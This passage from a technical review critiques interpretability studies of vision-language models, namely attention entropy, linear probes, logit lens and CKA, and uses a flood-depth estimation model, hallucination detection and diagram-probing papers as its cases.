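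In another test, Mann and colleagues set individual dimensions of a layer's hidden state, which they call neurons, to zero. Zeroing the five that mattered most to LLaVA's probe at layer 31 lowered accuracy from 54.5% to 52.5% overall, and from 100% to 91.7% on questions about identifying objects. Zeroing five random neurons had no effect. Zeroing ten chosen neurons lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in PaliGemma and had no effect in Qwen2-VL. They infer that LLaVA concentrates information about reliability in a few neurons, while the other two models spread it widely.

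The evidence for this contrast is weak. The 8.3-point drop covers only one type of question and could be a single error in twelve. The comparable overall losses are 2.0, 0.7 and 0 points. LLaVA's 2.0-point loss is a net change of four answers out of 200. Even if four answers became wrong and none became right, that could be chance, since four coin flips all land the same way 12.5% of the time.

Several numbers in the paper also conflict:

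| Quantity | One value | Conflicting value |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of switching off a single LLaVA neuron | Average drop of 30.1% | At most 0.5 points |
| PaliGemma's accuracy with ten neurons off | 96.3% | Must be a whole percentage if the set has 100 questions |
| Changes in Qwen2-VL's accuracy | All within 2 points | Gains of 3 and 5 points |
| Feed-forward share of the margin's growth | About 70 to 82% | 47.6 to 82.1% |
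| Number of POPE questions | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| LLaVA probe on the last layer | AUROC of 0.620 | Layer 31, the last, recommended for probing |

The last conflict matters most here because, if the last layer really gives 0.620, the attention probe beats it, and the advantage of hidden states depends on choosing the right layer. The paper reports the same correlation for entropy each time. The correlation's interval is as wide as expected from 3,090 answers, but three models answering every question would give 9,270, so it is unclear how the study pooled the models' answers.

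This result is good evidence against using head-averaged entropy to decide whether to trust an answer, but much weaker evidence against using entropy to locate task content. Suppose the heads in one layer focus on the waterline in every flood photograph, and the model's mistakes arise because later layers estimate the height incorrectly. Entropy in that first layer would not predict which answers are correct, but it would still help a researcher find a layer where the model attends closely to part of the image.

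### Hallucinated objects in captions

Other studies do find a link between entropy and errors, mostly when a model describing an image mentions an object that is not there. *Tracing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Dynamic Attention Localization* tested two older VLMs, Shikra and MiniGPT-4, on 500 images. Entropy was lower for real objects than for hallucinated ones in every layer. *Correcting Visual Blur Induced by Attention Distraction to Reduce Hallucinations* found a difference in the same direction, and *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) proposes detecting hallucinations from entropy over whole objects instead of patches.

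Nguyen, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Global Scores*, use a measure that filters out sinks. For each object word in a caption, they average the attention over heads, keep the top 10% of patches, group neighbouring ones and drop the small groups, which are often sinks. The score for a layer is

(1 − m) × Ĥ,

where m is the attention in the remaining groups and Ĥ is the entropy of the attention outside the top 10%, divided by log n. A classifier trained on the scores from all layers separated real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.86 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.93 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.90 for InternVL-2.5.

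Different tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with the near-zero correlation that Mann and colleagues found. An object word in a caption refers to something with a location in the image, so attention can concentrate there, but the answer "no" has no such location. Hallucinated words may also tend to come later in captions, where attention could be more diffuse anyway, so it would help to compare words at similar positions.

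On POPE, the detector by Nguyen and colleagues reached an AUROC of only 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5, close to the 0.725 from the attention probe by Mann and colleagues, even though the detector also measured how well the hidden states of words and patches match. A trained classifier seems able to find some information about correctness in attention across many layers that a single entropy value misses. In captions, classifiers also did worse when limited to one block of LLaVA's layers, at 0.65 to 0.72 compared with 0.86 for all layers.

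### Comparing entropy within one answer

Entropy is more useful for describing how a model's attention changes between two stages of the same run. Some VLMs generate latent tokens before they answer. These are vectors that stand for no word, and researchers hoped that they would work like a visual sketchpad. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, measured the gap

ΔHℓ = Hℓ(answer positions) − Hℓ(latent positions)

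at every layer ℓ. A positive gap means that the model attends to the image more narrowly while it generates latent tokens.

The comparison covered six models, two from each of three training methods called MVH, ILVR and Monet. In the MVH and ILVR models, the entropy gap between answer and latent positions peaked at 1.90 to 2.43, between layers 25 and 27, which means that attention covered roughly 7 to 11 times as many effective patches at answer positions as at latent ones. In the Monet models, the gap peaked at only 0.38 and 0.61. All six models had similar accuracy on V*, a test of finding small details in large images, so accuracy alone did not show this difference in behaviour.

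Both entropies come from the same image, layer and number of patches, so comparing them avoids some of the usual problems. Comparing a layer on the same images before and after fine-tuning has a similar advantage. The next section covers the entropy changes in Fuad and colleagues' flood-depth model.

Replacing the contents of the latent tokens with zeros, noise or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points, so narrow attention did not mean that these tokens stored visual information.

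Guo and colleagues then tested whether the narrow attention itself helps. They took questions that three of the models got right with latent tokens and wrong without them. They removed the latent tokens and changed only how the answer positions distributed their attention over the image. Copying the attention pattern from the latent positions corrected 36 to 47% of the answers. An equally concentrated pattern at random locations corrected 33 to 42%, which was not reliably different. Placing the attention on the correct patches corrected 49 to 60%.

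The first two patterns have the same entropy, so entropy could not have shown which one had attention on the relevant patches. The test is also weaker evidence for the value of focus than it appears, because every answer in the set was initially wrong. If each question has four options, switching to a different option at random would correct a third of the answers on average.

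## What happens when the four measures are combined in one model?

In an August 2026 paper, Fuad and colleagues applied linear probes, the logit lens, CKA and attention entropy to one fine-tuned model, then used the results to argue for training only some of its layers. An earlier preprint on the same model, Fuad and Qian's *LLM-Powered Flood Depth Estimation from Social Media Imagery* (March 2026), has fuller tables, so readers can recompute many of the numbers behind the conclusions.

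### The model and the test images

Few photographs of floods come with an exact water depth, so Fuad and colleagues rendered street scenes in Unreal Engine 5, a game engine, where they could set the water level. They fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision on about 610,000 of these images. The first 340,416 showed one vehicle each, with depths in 5 cm steps, and the rest showed several vehicles, with depths in 1 cm steps.

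All 40 decoder layers had LoRA adapters, while the vision encoder and the connector stayed frozen. The prompt gave the weather and the vehicle's tyre height and ground clearance. The model had to reply with one line of JSON, such as {"flood_depth_cm": 15}. On held-out synthetic images, its answers were off by 0.40 cm on average, and 97.6% of them were within 5 cm.

For the layer analysis, the researchers ran 480 synthetic images through the base model and the tuned one. The images cover eight depths from 5 to 40 cm, three vehicle classes and four kinds of weather, with five images for each combination. The table gives the results for the eight cross-attention layers. CKA compares the two models, and the entropy change is the tuned model's value minus the base model's.

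| Layer | Probe R², base | Probe R², tuned | CKA | Entropy change | Top logit-lens tokens, tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.301 | −0.317 | 0.685 | +0.039 | Code fragments |
| 8 | −0.322 | −0.270 | 0.852 | −0.116 | Code fragments |
| 13 | −0.333 | −0.324 | 0.457 | −0.304 | Code fragments |
| 18 | −0.305 | −0.355 | 0.506 | −0.248 | Code fragments |
| 23 | −0.259 | 0.513 | 0.679 | −0.129 | Code fragments |
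| 28 | −0.200 | 0.559 | 0.749 | −0.201 | Fragments, "units" |
| 33 | −0.232 | 0.553 | 0.698 | −0.027 | Symbols and numbers |
| 38 | −0.305 | 0.551 | 0.775 | +0.088 | "the", "depth", "23" |

The four measures point to different layers. Probes on the tuned model first succeed at layer 23, but number tokens first appear in the logit lens at layer 33. Attention entropy falls most at layer 13. CKA, computed for all 40 layers, is lowest at layer 17 (0.395).

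### Restructure, then encode

Fuad and colleagues interpret these results as two stages, in which layers 13 to 22 reorganise the visual features and the layers from 23 onwards turn them into a numerical depth. They say their central finding is that the layers that drifted most during fine-tuning are not the ones from which a probe can read the depth.

The architecture makes this plausible, since a change anywhere in layers 13 to 22 can alter layer 23's queries and so affect which image features it picks up. But layers 13 to 22 might also have changed because the model learned to answer in JSON or stopped representing the weather. The 480 images are labelled for weather and vehicle class, so probes for these properties could test what changed in the middle layers.

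The paper also concludes from layer 13 that spatial selectivity is necessary but not sufficient for encoding depth. Layer 13 supports "not sufficient", since its attention narrowed the most and its probe still failed. "Necessary" does not fit the table, because at layer 38 attention became slightly more diffuse after fine-tuning and the probe still reached an R² of 0.551.

Fuad and Qian also mention that blocking layer 13's attention reduced the tuned model's error by 0.55 cm, which they take as evidence that the layer is harmful. That would count against the idea that layer 13 does preparatory work for layer 23. However, 0.55 cm is more than the model's average error of 0.40 cm, so the blocking test must have used images or settings on which the model had larger errors.

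### Most of the drift arrives in steps

The CKA scores for all 40 layers show that, after layer 3, CKA changes more at cross-attention layers than at other layers, a pattern the two-stage description leaves out. At the seven cross-attention layers, the score differs from that of the previous layer by 0.149 on average. At the other 29 layers, the average difference is 0.013 and the largest is 0.041.

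| Cross-attention layer | CKA one layer earlier | CKA at this layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.650 | 0.852 |
| 13 | 0.823 | 0.457 |
| 18 | 0.395 | 0.506 |
| 23 | 0.481 | 0.679 |
| 28 | 0.639 | 0.749 |
| 33 | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| 38 | 0.728 | 0.775 |

Most of the difference between the two models appears at layer 13 rather than building up gradually through layer 22. The residual stream carries it forward until layer 23 adds new image features. This pattern makes sense in a model where image information can enter only at cross-attention layers.

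Layer 23 is a cross-attention layer, which affects how to interpret its higher CKA. Fuad and colleagues write that layers 23 to 38 keep representations comparable to those of the base model. But a cross-attention layer can raise CKA by adding a large component that the base and fine-tuned models share, even if fine-tuning changed the layer a lot. Fine-tuning changed layer 23's adapter weights more than those of any other cross-attention layer.

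CKA was undefined at layers 0 to 2, as it would be if every image came with the same text. The training prompts, however, listed each vehicle's dimensions. Either the analysis used a fixed prompt without them, or the researchers measured a position that comes before them. A fixed prompt would mean that the probes examined the model without information it had relied on in training. (Ordinary CKA also has an upward bias with 480 images, and the bias can differ between layers.)

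### Does depth first become decodable at layer 23?

In Fuad and Qian's results, R² rises by 0.868, from −0.355 at layer 18 to 0.513 at layer 23. They call this a sharp transition but give its size as 0.772, which is the difference between the tuned and the base model at layer 23.

Neither version reports probes for layers 19 to 22, so the depth could have become decodable at any layer from 19 to 23. Fuad and colleagues say their method takes about 40 forward passes and 40 ridge probes, which suggests that they may have probed every layer. Publishing those scores would show which layer it was. For now, the jump in CKA is a modest reason to favour layer 23, because it shows that the hidden states changed abruptly there and hardly at all in the four layers before.

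The base model's probes had a negative R² at every layer, which Fuad and Qian take to mean that depth is not linearly decodable from the model. This interpretation needs care, because the probes' mean errors at every layer, between 8.3 and 9.8 cm, were lower than the 10 cm that would result from guessing 22.5 cm for every image. That constant guess would have an R² of 0.

Both can be true if a few predictions are very far off, because R² depends on squared errors. At layer 33 of the base model, for example, the mean error was 8.34 cm. If the errors followed a normal distribution and the test images were spread evenly over the eight depths, R² would be about 0.17, but the reported value is −0.232. Overfitting is a likely cause, since each probe presumably had 4,096 inputs and at most 480 examples. Limiting every prediction to the range from 5 to 40 cm would easily have shown how much the most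 extreme ones matter.

Still, the lower mean errors don't prove that the base model's layers encode depth linearly. The preprint does not give the size of the test set, the token position or the strength of the penalty on large weights. If the test set was 96 images, a fifth of the total, the mean error at layer 33 has a standard error of about 1 cm, so the 1.7 cm advantage over a constant guess could be partly luck.

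The base model's own answers give conflicting evidence about whether its hidden states contain depth information. Fuad and Qian report that its best combination of prompt and image input reached an R² of 0.612. A test on 1,000 images gave a mean error of 4.28 cm with a prompt that spelled out the JSON format. Answers that accurate would require depth information in the hidden states. But in a test on 4,971 images, the best of seven prompts had a mean error of 14.07 cm. If the depths were evenly spread, always guessing the middle of the range would give a smaller error.

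### How much depth can the probe read?

The best probe on the tuned model, at layer 38, had a mean error of 4.52 cm. For comparison, a rule that correctly sorted floods as above or below 22.5 cm, then predicted 12.5 cm for the shallow ones and 32.5 cm for the deep ones, would have a mean error of 5.0 cm and an R² of 0.76 on the eight depths in the analysis. The highest R² among the actual probes was 0.559. They were slightly more accurate than this rule on typical images but made larger errors on others.

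The model's answers have a mean error of 0.40 cm, which makes them more than ten times as accurate as the probes' estimates, although they come from a different test set. The probes' small number of training examples may explain some of the difference. The depth may also be stored in a nonlinear form, or become precise only at the position where the model writes the number. The probe results therefore support the claim that layer 23 carries coarse depth information, but they don't show where the centimetre-level estimate is located.

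From layer 23 to layer 38, the probe's R² stays between 0.51 and 0.56. It is unclear whether layers 28, 33 and 38 each contribute depth information or just pass along what is already there. An experiment on the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 Vision shows why this matters. *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) switched off some of its cross-attention layers and measured performance on general questions about images:

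| Cross-attention layers left on | Performance relative to the full model (%) |
|---|---|
| Layers 10 to 65 | 103.5 |
| Layers 15 to 65 | 99.8 |
| Only those before 10 or after 65 | 39.5 |

The 90-billion-parameter model has 100 decoder layers, so the late cross-attention layers, in the last third of the network, were unnecessary for these questions. At the same relative depth in the 11-billion-parameter model, the useful range would run from about layer 4 to layer 26, which includes layer 13 but excludes layers 28, 33 and 38. A model tuned for floods may well behave differently, but this result is a reason not to assume that high probe scores in late layers mean cross-attention to the image is necessary there.

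### The number tokens are not depths

The logit lens results seem to fit the two-stage account, because numbers appear at layer 33, after depth has become decodable. The numbers are "59", which appeared nine times, and "426", which appeared three times, but no label in the training data is above 40 cm. If the counts refer to all 480 images, "59" appeared for fewer than 2% of them.

The lens result at layer 33 shows at most a general shift towards numbers. Even that is uncertain, because the model's answer begins with an opening brace and the field name, and the depth value comes several tokens later. Even a model that encodes the depth perfectly should favour the brace at the last position of the prompt.

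A better test would insert the beginning of the JSON line and apply the lens just before the number. Mann and colleagues do something similar for open-ended questions by computing the margin for the first content token of the reference answer. With a margin like this, the flood study could have scored the correct depth at each layer, but it reports only lists of frequent tokens.

In the base model, scene words such as "flooded" and "cars" appear from layer 28, and "vehicles" is common at layer 33. Fine-tuning seems to have replaced the model's tendency to describe the scene with a tendency to produce the required format. The late layers did change, but the change is not specific to depth.

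### The sharper attention is still diffuse

Averaged over the eight cross-attention layers, entropy fell from 7.264 to 7.152. If the researchers used natural logarithms, this is a drop from about 1,430 to 1,280 effective image positions, and at layer 13, where entropy fell most, from about 1,500 to 1,100. If they used base 2, the averages are about 154 and 142. With either base, the tuned model's attention is narrower but still spread well beyond the few patches that show the waterline.

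If the entropies were computed with natural logarithms, the images must also have taken up more than one 560-pixel tile, because four of the sixteen reported values exceed 7.378, the maximum entropy for one tile. Such values are possible because PyTorch's model builders, the library code that assembles the model, allow up to four tiles per image.

Entropy also doesn't show whether attention moved to the vehicle. *Efficient LLaMA-3.2-Vision by Trimming Cross-attended Visual Features* (2025) found that certain image tokens consistently attract attention in the untuned model, and that this pattern changes little from one cross-attention layer to the next. Entropy at layer 13 would fall if fine-tuning only put more weight on those tokens.

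The entropy calculation may also be wrong. In a separate prompt comparison on the base model, Fuad and Qian report negative average entropies for four of seven prompts, including one of −345. Correct attention weights cannot give a negative entropy. The values for the 480 images look reasonable, but Fuad and Qian should check whether the same code produced them. In the prompt comparison, they also found almost no correlation between attention patterns and the size of the error (r = 0.032).

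### The composite score

Fuad and colleagues combined their results into one ranking of the eight cross-attention layers. For each measure, they rescaled the values so that the lowest layer gets 0 and the highest gets 1:

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value).

The composite is the plain average of five such scores: drift, the fall in entropy ("entropy focus"), the probe's gain in R² over the base model, the size of the adapter's weight change, and a score that the August paper labels "Logit Lens". The last column below recalculates the composite without drift and entropy focus.

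| Layer | "Logit Lens" | Weight change | Probe gain | Drift | Entropy focus | Composite | Rank | Rank without drift and entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.316 | 0.000 | 0.037 | 0.422 | 0.125 | 0.180 | 8 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.970 | 0.054 | 0.112 | 0.000 | 0.520 | 0.331 | 7 | 6 |
| 13 | 0.000 | 0.220 | 0.066 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.457 | 6 | 8 |
| 18 | 0.786 | 0.877 | 0.000 | 0.877 | 0.857 | 0.679 | 2 | 5 |
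| 23 | 0.939 | 1.000 | 0.908 | 0.438 | 0.555 | 0.768 | 1 | 1 |
| 28 | 0.490 | 0.692 | 0.893 | 0.261 | 0.738 | 0.615 | 3 | 3 |
| 33 | 0.500 | 0.454 | 0.922 | 0.390 | 0.293 | 0.512 | 4 | 4 |
| 38 | 1.000 | 0.329 | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.000 | 0.505 | 5 | 2 |

Layer 18 has the second-highest composite score, although its probe gain is the lowest of the eight layers. It ranks that high mostly because of its weight change, drift and entropy focus. Averaging these with the probe gain assumes that they all measure the same thing, and in this model they don't. Across the eight layers, probe gain correlates at −0.45 with drift and −0.39 with entropy focus, though with so few layers, both correlations could be chance. But the composite also treats drift as a sign of importance, while the paper's central finding is that the layers with the most drift are not the ones that encode depth.

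Drift and entropy focus are correlated (0.63), so together they can raise a layer's rank even when the probe results don't. Layer 23 ranks first with or without these two measures, which makes its position the most robust part of the result.

The probe column has a smaller problem because it uses the gain over the base model, whose scores are negative and depend heavily on how badly each probe overfitted. Layer 38 gets the highest score because its base probe was worse than those at layers 28 and 33, even though the tuned model's R² was slightly higher at those two layers.

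### The "Logit Lens" column comes from another experiment

Layer 8's high score in the "Logit Lens" column is odd, because the lens showed only code fragments there. The explanation is in Fuad and Qian's preprint, which has the same table with the same numbers but heads this column "Ablation Freq."

The researchers tested all 255 non-empty subsets of the eight cross-attention layers under 383 conditions, each with its own combination of prompt, weather, water depth and, for single-vehicle images, vehicle class. For each condition they recorded which subset gave the smallest error, then counted how often each layer was in the best subset.

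The percentages in the preprint work out to 184 of 383 conditions for layer 38, the highest count, and 86 for layer 13, the lowest. When rescaled using this range, the other six scores in the column all correspond to whole numbers of conditions, to within 0.001. This is strong evidence that the March heading is correct and that the composite contains no logit-lens measurement. A ranking based only on the two columns labeled probe and lens in August would put layer 38 first, followed by 23, 33, 28 and 8, but it would actually combine probes with this subset count.

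The count is also a poor measure of depth information. Every condition has a single true depth, so a subset of layers that makes the model always answer "20" has no error in the 20 cm conditions. In 64 of the 383 conditions, the best subset had an error of exactly zero. Choosing the best of 255 subsets also favours lucky ones, unless the researchers test the chosen subset on new images. The preprint's main result, that the best subsets cut the average error from 12.46 to 4.76 cm, has both problems.

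### From the ranking to the smaller models

Fuad and colleagues trained two further models with adapters in only some cross-attention layers. FloodLlama-MI5 has them in layers 8, 18, 23, 33 and 38, and FloodLlama-MI6 adds layer 28. Neither choice follows the composite ranking. Both models include layer 8, which ranks seventh, and FloodLlama-MI5 leaves out layer 28, which ranks third.

The August paper acknowledges that no single threshold on the ranking would give the right layers, so the researchers searched over combinations and kept the two that did best on validation images. This is a sensible way to choose layers, but because the final choice was based on accuracy, the models' success is only weak evidence that the ranking was useful. If recalculated without drift and entropy focus, the ranking would have picked exactly the six layers of the larger model, but nobody could have known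 in advance to leave those two measures out.

In a more direct test, Fuad and Qian trained four configurations on 8,640 images and tested them on 960. One was an "anti-configuration" of layers that they expected to fail.

| Layers with adapters | Mean error (cm) | R² | Within 5 cm (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 18, 23, 28, 33, 38 | 3.526 | 0.711 | 81.0 |
| 8, 18, 23, 33, 38 | 3.969 | 0.696 | 77.4 |
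| 18, 23, 38 | 4.411 | 0.600 | 75.2 |
| 3, 13 | 6.073 | 0.353 | 65.6 |

(The R² of 0.696 looks like a slip for 0.669, which is what the root-mean-square error in the same row implies.)

They describe layers 3 and 13 as the two with the lowest composite scores, but layer 8 scores lower than layer 13. More importantly, the error rises steadily as the number of layers falls, and the anti-configuration has the fewest. A straight line through the other three results predicts an error of about 4.7 cm for two layers. The actual error was 6.1 cm, which is some evidence that layers 3 and 13 are worse places for adapters than most. A fair comparison would require training adapters on other pairs, such as 18 and 23. The anti-configuration still learned a good deal, with an error well below the 10 cm of a constant guess, so depth estimation doesn't depend on changing layer 23's weights.

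### Where the saving in parameters comes from

According to the August paper, the fully tuned model has 54.4 million trainable parameters, the six-layer model has 7.86 million, and the five-layer model has 6.55 million. Fuad and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 86 to 88%.

The dimensions listed by PyTorch make it possible to recount. A rank-16 adapter for a matrix with d_in inputs and d_out outputs has 16 × (d_in + d_out) trainable numbers. Each decoder layer has seven such matrices:

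| Matrices in one layer | Dimensions | Trainable numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output | 4,096 and 4,096 | 2 × 131,072 |
| Key and value | 4,096 and 1,024 | 2 × 81,920 |
| Three feed-forward matrices | 4,096 and 14,336 | 3 × 294,912 |
| Total | | 1,310,720 |

Adapters on five layers would have 6.55 million weights, and adapters on six would have 7.86 million. Both totals match the reported figures exactly, so the adapters must cover the feed-forward matrices too, although the August paper mentions only the four attention matrices. Adapters on all 40 layers would have 52.4 million weights, as the preprint reports. That total matches the 0.49% of the model's weights given in both versions, so 54.4 million is probably a typing error.

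Adapters in all eight cross-attention layers would need 10.5 million parameters, 80% fewer than the full model. About 91% of the five-layer model's saving comes from dropping the adapters in the 32 self-attention layers (92% if the full model really has 54.4 million parameters). The rest comes from using only five of the eight cross-attention layers. The four measures did not contribute to the larger saving, because the composite never ranked the self-attention layers.

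Fuad and Qian justify the focus on cross-attention layers by describing the weight changes as concentrated in layers 18, 23, 28, 33 and 38. However, their totals suggest that most of the change is in the other 35 layers. The five layers change by 150 to 206 each, while the sum over all types of matrices is about 3,717, so they account for about a quarter of the total if both figures use the same units.

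Two controls would show what the layer selection contributed: a model with adapters in all eight cross-attention layers, and a set of models with adapters in five cross-attention layers chosen at random. Neither version reports either control. If five random layers did about as well as the selected ones, the practical lesson would be that adapters in a few cross-attention layers are enough for this task.

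The estimate of 40 forward passes and 40 probes also leaves out the compute needed to fully tune the model. Three of the five columns in the composite compare the base model with the fully tuned one, and the weight changes come from that model too. A researcher must therefore finish the full training run before learning which layers to train in the run that uses less compute. This could still be worthwhile if the choice of layers carries over to later models or new data.

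### How accurate are the smaller models?

On synthetic images, the August paper reports the following results.

| Model | Mean error (cm) | Exact (%) | Within 5 cm (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully tuned | 0.40 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 0.951 |
| Six layers | 0.78 | 89.4 | 95.8 | 0.937 |
| Five layers | 0.80 | 88.1 | 95.1 | 0.931 |

Fuad and colleagues acknowledge that the smaller models roughly double the mean error, but argue that this is acceptable because a driver only needs to know the depth to within about 5 cm. That is a reasonable standard for deciding whether a road is passable.

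The size of the loss is less certain than the table suggests. If the test set is balanced over depths from 1 to 40 cm, as the paper says, the fully tuned model's overall error should be close to the average of its errors across four equal depth ranges. In the preprint, those errors average 0.50 cm, not the reported 0.40 cm. Another table in the preprint gives the model's error as 0.796 cm, which would mean that the smaller models lost no accuracy. The R² and root-mean-square error in the August paper also imply that the fully tuned model's test images varied less in depth than those of the other two models. The fully tuned model may have been tested on an older, easier test set.

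The preprint listed 95.1% and 95.8% as projections for the two smaller models, which were still being trained. The August paper reports the same percentages as results. The finished models may have matched the projections exactly, but anyone relying on these numbers would want to see the predictions they were calculated from.

Results on real photographs are more encouraging. The baseline is STURM-FloodDepth, an existing system that sorts vehicles into three levels: no flooding, water up to about 30 cm, and deeper water. With a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning, the six-layer model classified 98.62% of images correctly, the fully tuned model 98.13% and the five-layer model 97.23%. STURM-FloodDepth classified 86.61% correctly.

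The six-layer model and the fully tuned one are practically tied when their scores are averaged the same way. The six-layer model's 98.62% weights each of the three levels by its number of images, while the fully tuned model's 98.13% is a plain average of the levels. Weighting the fully tuned model's score by the image counts in the preprint raises it to about 98.5%. The August paper reports a test set of 300 images and the preprint reports 3,034. Only the larger number fits, since 98.62% is not a possible score on 300 images. With either test-set size, all three models lead STURM-FloodDepth by too much for the difference to be chance.

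Fuad and Qian also tested the smaller models on images with part of the vehicle, such as a tyre, masked. The five-layer model's share of answers within 5 cm fell from 94.8% to 85.4%, and the six-layer model's from 90.2% to 87.9%. Fuad and colleagues interpret layer 28 as a backup route for depth information when occlusion weakens layer 23. Blocking layer 23 in both models would test that explanation directly. The masking results could also reflect ordinary variation between training runs, because each configuration appears to have been trained only once.

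### Limits that the paper states

Fuad and colleagues name three limitations. They studied a single architecture, and the role of layer 23 may change with a different vision encoder, model size or arrangement of cross-attention layers. Their real photographs include too few night scenes, deep floods and scenes without vehicles. The model's errors grow in water deeper than 30 cm, which covers the wheel arches that the model apparently relies on.

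The researchers plan to repeat the analysis on Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, and suggest that their ranking could work for any VLM with identifiable fusion layers. Every decoder layer in Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT can combine image and text, so the researchers would have to rank them all, including the kind they excluded from the ranking in Llama 3.2 Vision.

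## Where have studies found task information, and do they agree?

The flood study maps one task in one model. Other studies have looked for information about dog breeds, diagrams, traffic scenes and types of question, and found it at different layers. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models, but much of it comes from what each study tried to decode and at which token positions.

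### Dog breeds under changing prompts

Yu and Lee (2025), in *How Multimodal LLMs Solve Image Tasks*, tried to work out what each decoder layer does by changing the question while keeping the image the same. They took photographs of dogs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and asked whether the image showed an animal, to be answered yes or no. At every layer they trained a linear probe to predict the dog's breed from the last token's hidden state. They then tested the same probes, without retraining, on new photographs with three kinds of changed prompt:

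- New wording, such as "picture" for "image" or "feature" for "show". The answer is still "yes".
- New content, with "plane" in place of "animal". The answer becomes "no".
- A new answer format, with 1 or 0 in place of yes or no.

They kept only photographs for which the model gave the expected answer to both the original and the changed prompt.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, new wording made little difference to accuracy in layers 1 to 4. Accuracy then fell before recovering in the later layers. At layer 13, it dropped by about 40% when "feature" replaced "show". When the prompt used "plane", accuracy stayed low through the last layer. When it used 1 and 0, accuracy rose from layer 12 to layer 15 and then declined. Yu and Lee interpret these curves as four stages and find the same stages in Qwen2-VL-7B at different depths.

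| Stage | LLaVA-1.5-7B (32 layers) | Qwen2-VL-7B (28 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Visual grounding | 1–4 | 1 |
| Lexical integration | 5–11 | 2–10 |
| Semantic reasoning | 12–15 | About 10–20 |
| Answer formatting | 16–32 | 21–28 |

Lexical integration, in which the model is supposed to combine the image with the wording of the question, ends about a third of the way through both models. The models differ mainly in the later answer formatting stage, which takes up 53% of LLaVA's layers and 29% of Qwen2-VL's. The boundaries are approximate, and in places the paper extends LLaVA's integration stage to layer 13, which overlaps with the reasoning stage.

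A third model, LLaVA-NeXT with LLaMA-3 8B, behaved much like LLaVA-1.5, although it uses four times as many visual tokens and was trained on different data. Yu and Lee conclude that the base language model's architecture determines how many layers each stage gets, but three models are too few to establish this. Qwen2-VL differs from the other two in its tokeniser, training text and image processing as well as its architecture, and the LLaVA-NeXT result shows only that one change of data and tokenisation made little difference.

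### What a drop in probe accuracy means

The stages rest on the assumption that if a new prompt lowers a probe's accuracy at some layer, that layer is processing whatever changed in the prompt. But the probe was trained on hidden states from one prompt, so its accuracy may drop because it works badly on states from another.

Suppose a probe tells beagles from pugs by one number in the hidden state, which is +1 for beagles and −1 for pugs, with the boundary at 0. Replacing "show" with "feature" in the prompt adds 1.5 to this number for every photograph. Beagles are now at 2.5 and pugs at 0.5, so the probe labels every dog a beagle, and with equal numbers of both breeds its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The layer still separates the breeds as well as before, so a probe retrained on the new prompt would be 100% accurate. The old probe would be too if the researcher subtracted the average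 shift.

In this example the image and the wording each add their own term to the hidden state and do not interact. A drop in accuracy therefore doesn't show that a layer integrates the two. Shifts like this are quite likely in the experiment because all the training photographs came with the same prompt. The prompt's contribution to the hidden state was roughly constant, so the probe could use it as part of its intercept. Changing the wording then changed that intercept.

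Yu and Lee do not report retraining their probes on the changed prompts. If retrained probes did as well as the originals, breed information would have survived the change of wording, and only its location in the hidden state would have moved. Training one probe on many wordings would also be a useful check, since it would favour directions that depend on the photograph rather than the prompt.

The stable accuracy in layers 1 to 4 is also ambiguous. A probe barely above chance has little accuracy to lose, and the paper describes the early rise in accuracy on the original prompt as subtle.

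The name "semantic reasoning" is the least supported by the data. The answer to the original question is "yes" for every photograph, so a probe cannot detect a decision that varies between photographs. The probes predict breed, which the question does not ask about. A direct test would include photographs without animals, train a probe to predict the model's answer under the yes/no format, and test it under the 1/0 format.

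The conclusion about late layers is better supported, because it is about the shift in the hidden states itself. From about layer 16, accuracy recovers if the model's next word is still "yes", and falls or stays low if it is "no" or "1". The last token's hidden state seems to depend increasingly on the next word and less on how the user phrased the question. Mann and colleagues' logit-lens results for the same model agree with this, since the margin of the correct answer changed little up to layer 16 and grew afterwards.

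### Nodes and arrows in diagrams

Unlike the dog experiment, which changes the prompt but keeps the property the same, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) kept the form of the task fixed and compared 11 properties in *Nodes Are Early, Edges Are Late*. They generated diagrams with five lettered nodes joined by arrows, called edges, and trained linear probes to predict properties such as the colour of node A or the direction of the edge between A and B. Each probe used the hidden state at a single position, either an image patch or a word of the question. Their main model was Qwen3-VL-8B.

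In pilot runs, some probes reached 100% accuracy by predicting the colour of whatever node was in the patch, without identifying node A. The researchers removed this shortcut by adding training diagrams in which the node or edge in question was missing and the correct label was "absent". The pilot results show that a layer map can easily reflect a simpler property than the one its author meant to measure.

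Node properties became linearly decodable in the vision encoder, mostly at patches near the node. The numbers of nodes and edges were also decodable in the encoder, at almost any patch, including blank background. Linear probes for most properties of individual edges scored near the chance threshold throughout the encoder. Those properties became clearly decodable only in the language decoder, at the words of the question that name the two nodes. These patterns held when the researchers moved node A, enlarged the nodes and edges, or used seven nodes instead of five.

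Part of this delay probably comes from probing one position at a time. A probe on a single image patch can predict the direction of the edge between A and B only if that patch combines information about two letters and an arrowhead that may lie far apart. Because the image comes before the question, the patch's representation also can't depend on which two nodes the user asks about. The words "A" and "B" in the question are the first positions that indicate which pieces to combine.

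The chance threshold is also stricter than it looks. For edge direction it is 50%, but the probe has a third option, "absent", which was correct for half of its training diagrams and for none of the test diagrams. A probe that guessed in proportion to the training labels would score only 25%. One that scored 45% would know something about the edge and still count as a failure. (Reporting the best patch in each layer pushes scores in the other direction.)

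The model's answers do not follow the order in which properties become decodable.

| Property | Chance (%) | Correct answers, original model (%) | After tuning only the language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 |
| Number of edges leaving node A | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 |
| Total number of edges | 20.0 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
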